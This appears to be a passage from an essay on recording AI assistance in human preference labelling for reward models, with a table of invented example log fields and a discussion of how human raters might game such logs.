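Developers who disclose AI help tend to describe the procedure without identifying the labels it affected. Liu and colleagues' 2025 account of the Skywork protocol gives enough detail for readers to dispute the term "human annotation", but it doesn't show which preferences a chatbot changed. OpenAI's 2024 announcement that it was starting to build AI critics into its labelling also gives no information about individual labels. The company's reported 2026 ban on AI use by contractors concerns help that raters find for themselves, so it doesn't rule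 out critics that OpenAI supplies.

The table shows what a fuller record might contain for one judgment in the ibuprofen case. The entries are invented.

| What to record | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | A, slightly better | Counting how often raters switch |
| Whether help appeared, and how the platform decided | Yes, with a 90 percent chance | Comparing assisted and unassisted labels |
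| The assistant's version and exact output | Version 3, critique of A's missing interaction | Measuring each assistant's pull and checking its claims |
| What the rater did with the output | Opened the leaflet, left the critique unedited | Separating checked from unchecked advice |
| Final judgment | B, slightly better | Training the reward model |
| Anonymous rater code and past use of the assistant | Rater 217, 640 assisted items | Detecting habits and estimating errors correctly |
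| Outside tools | Search allowed, no chatbot reported | Finding labels that only look unassisted |
| Whose preferences the label should represent | Authors of the guidelines | Deciding whether to correct toward unassisted labels |
| Rater's own account, on a random share of items | "My own judgment" | Comparing belief with measured influence |

Storing detailed logs costs little compared with paying the raters. The harder problem is that the logs also record how each rater works, minute by minute. Raters who expect to lose pay over the logs will learn to look independent, for example by editing a word of every critique, and those who fear dismissal won't report using a chatbot on a phone that the platform can't see. A developer who wants honest entries would have to promise not to use them against the raters.
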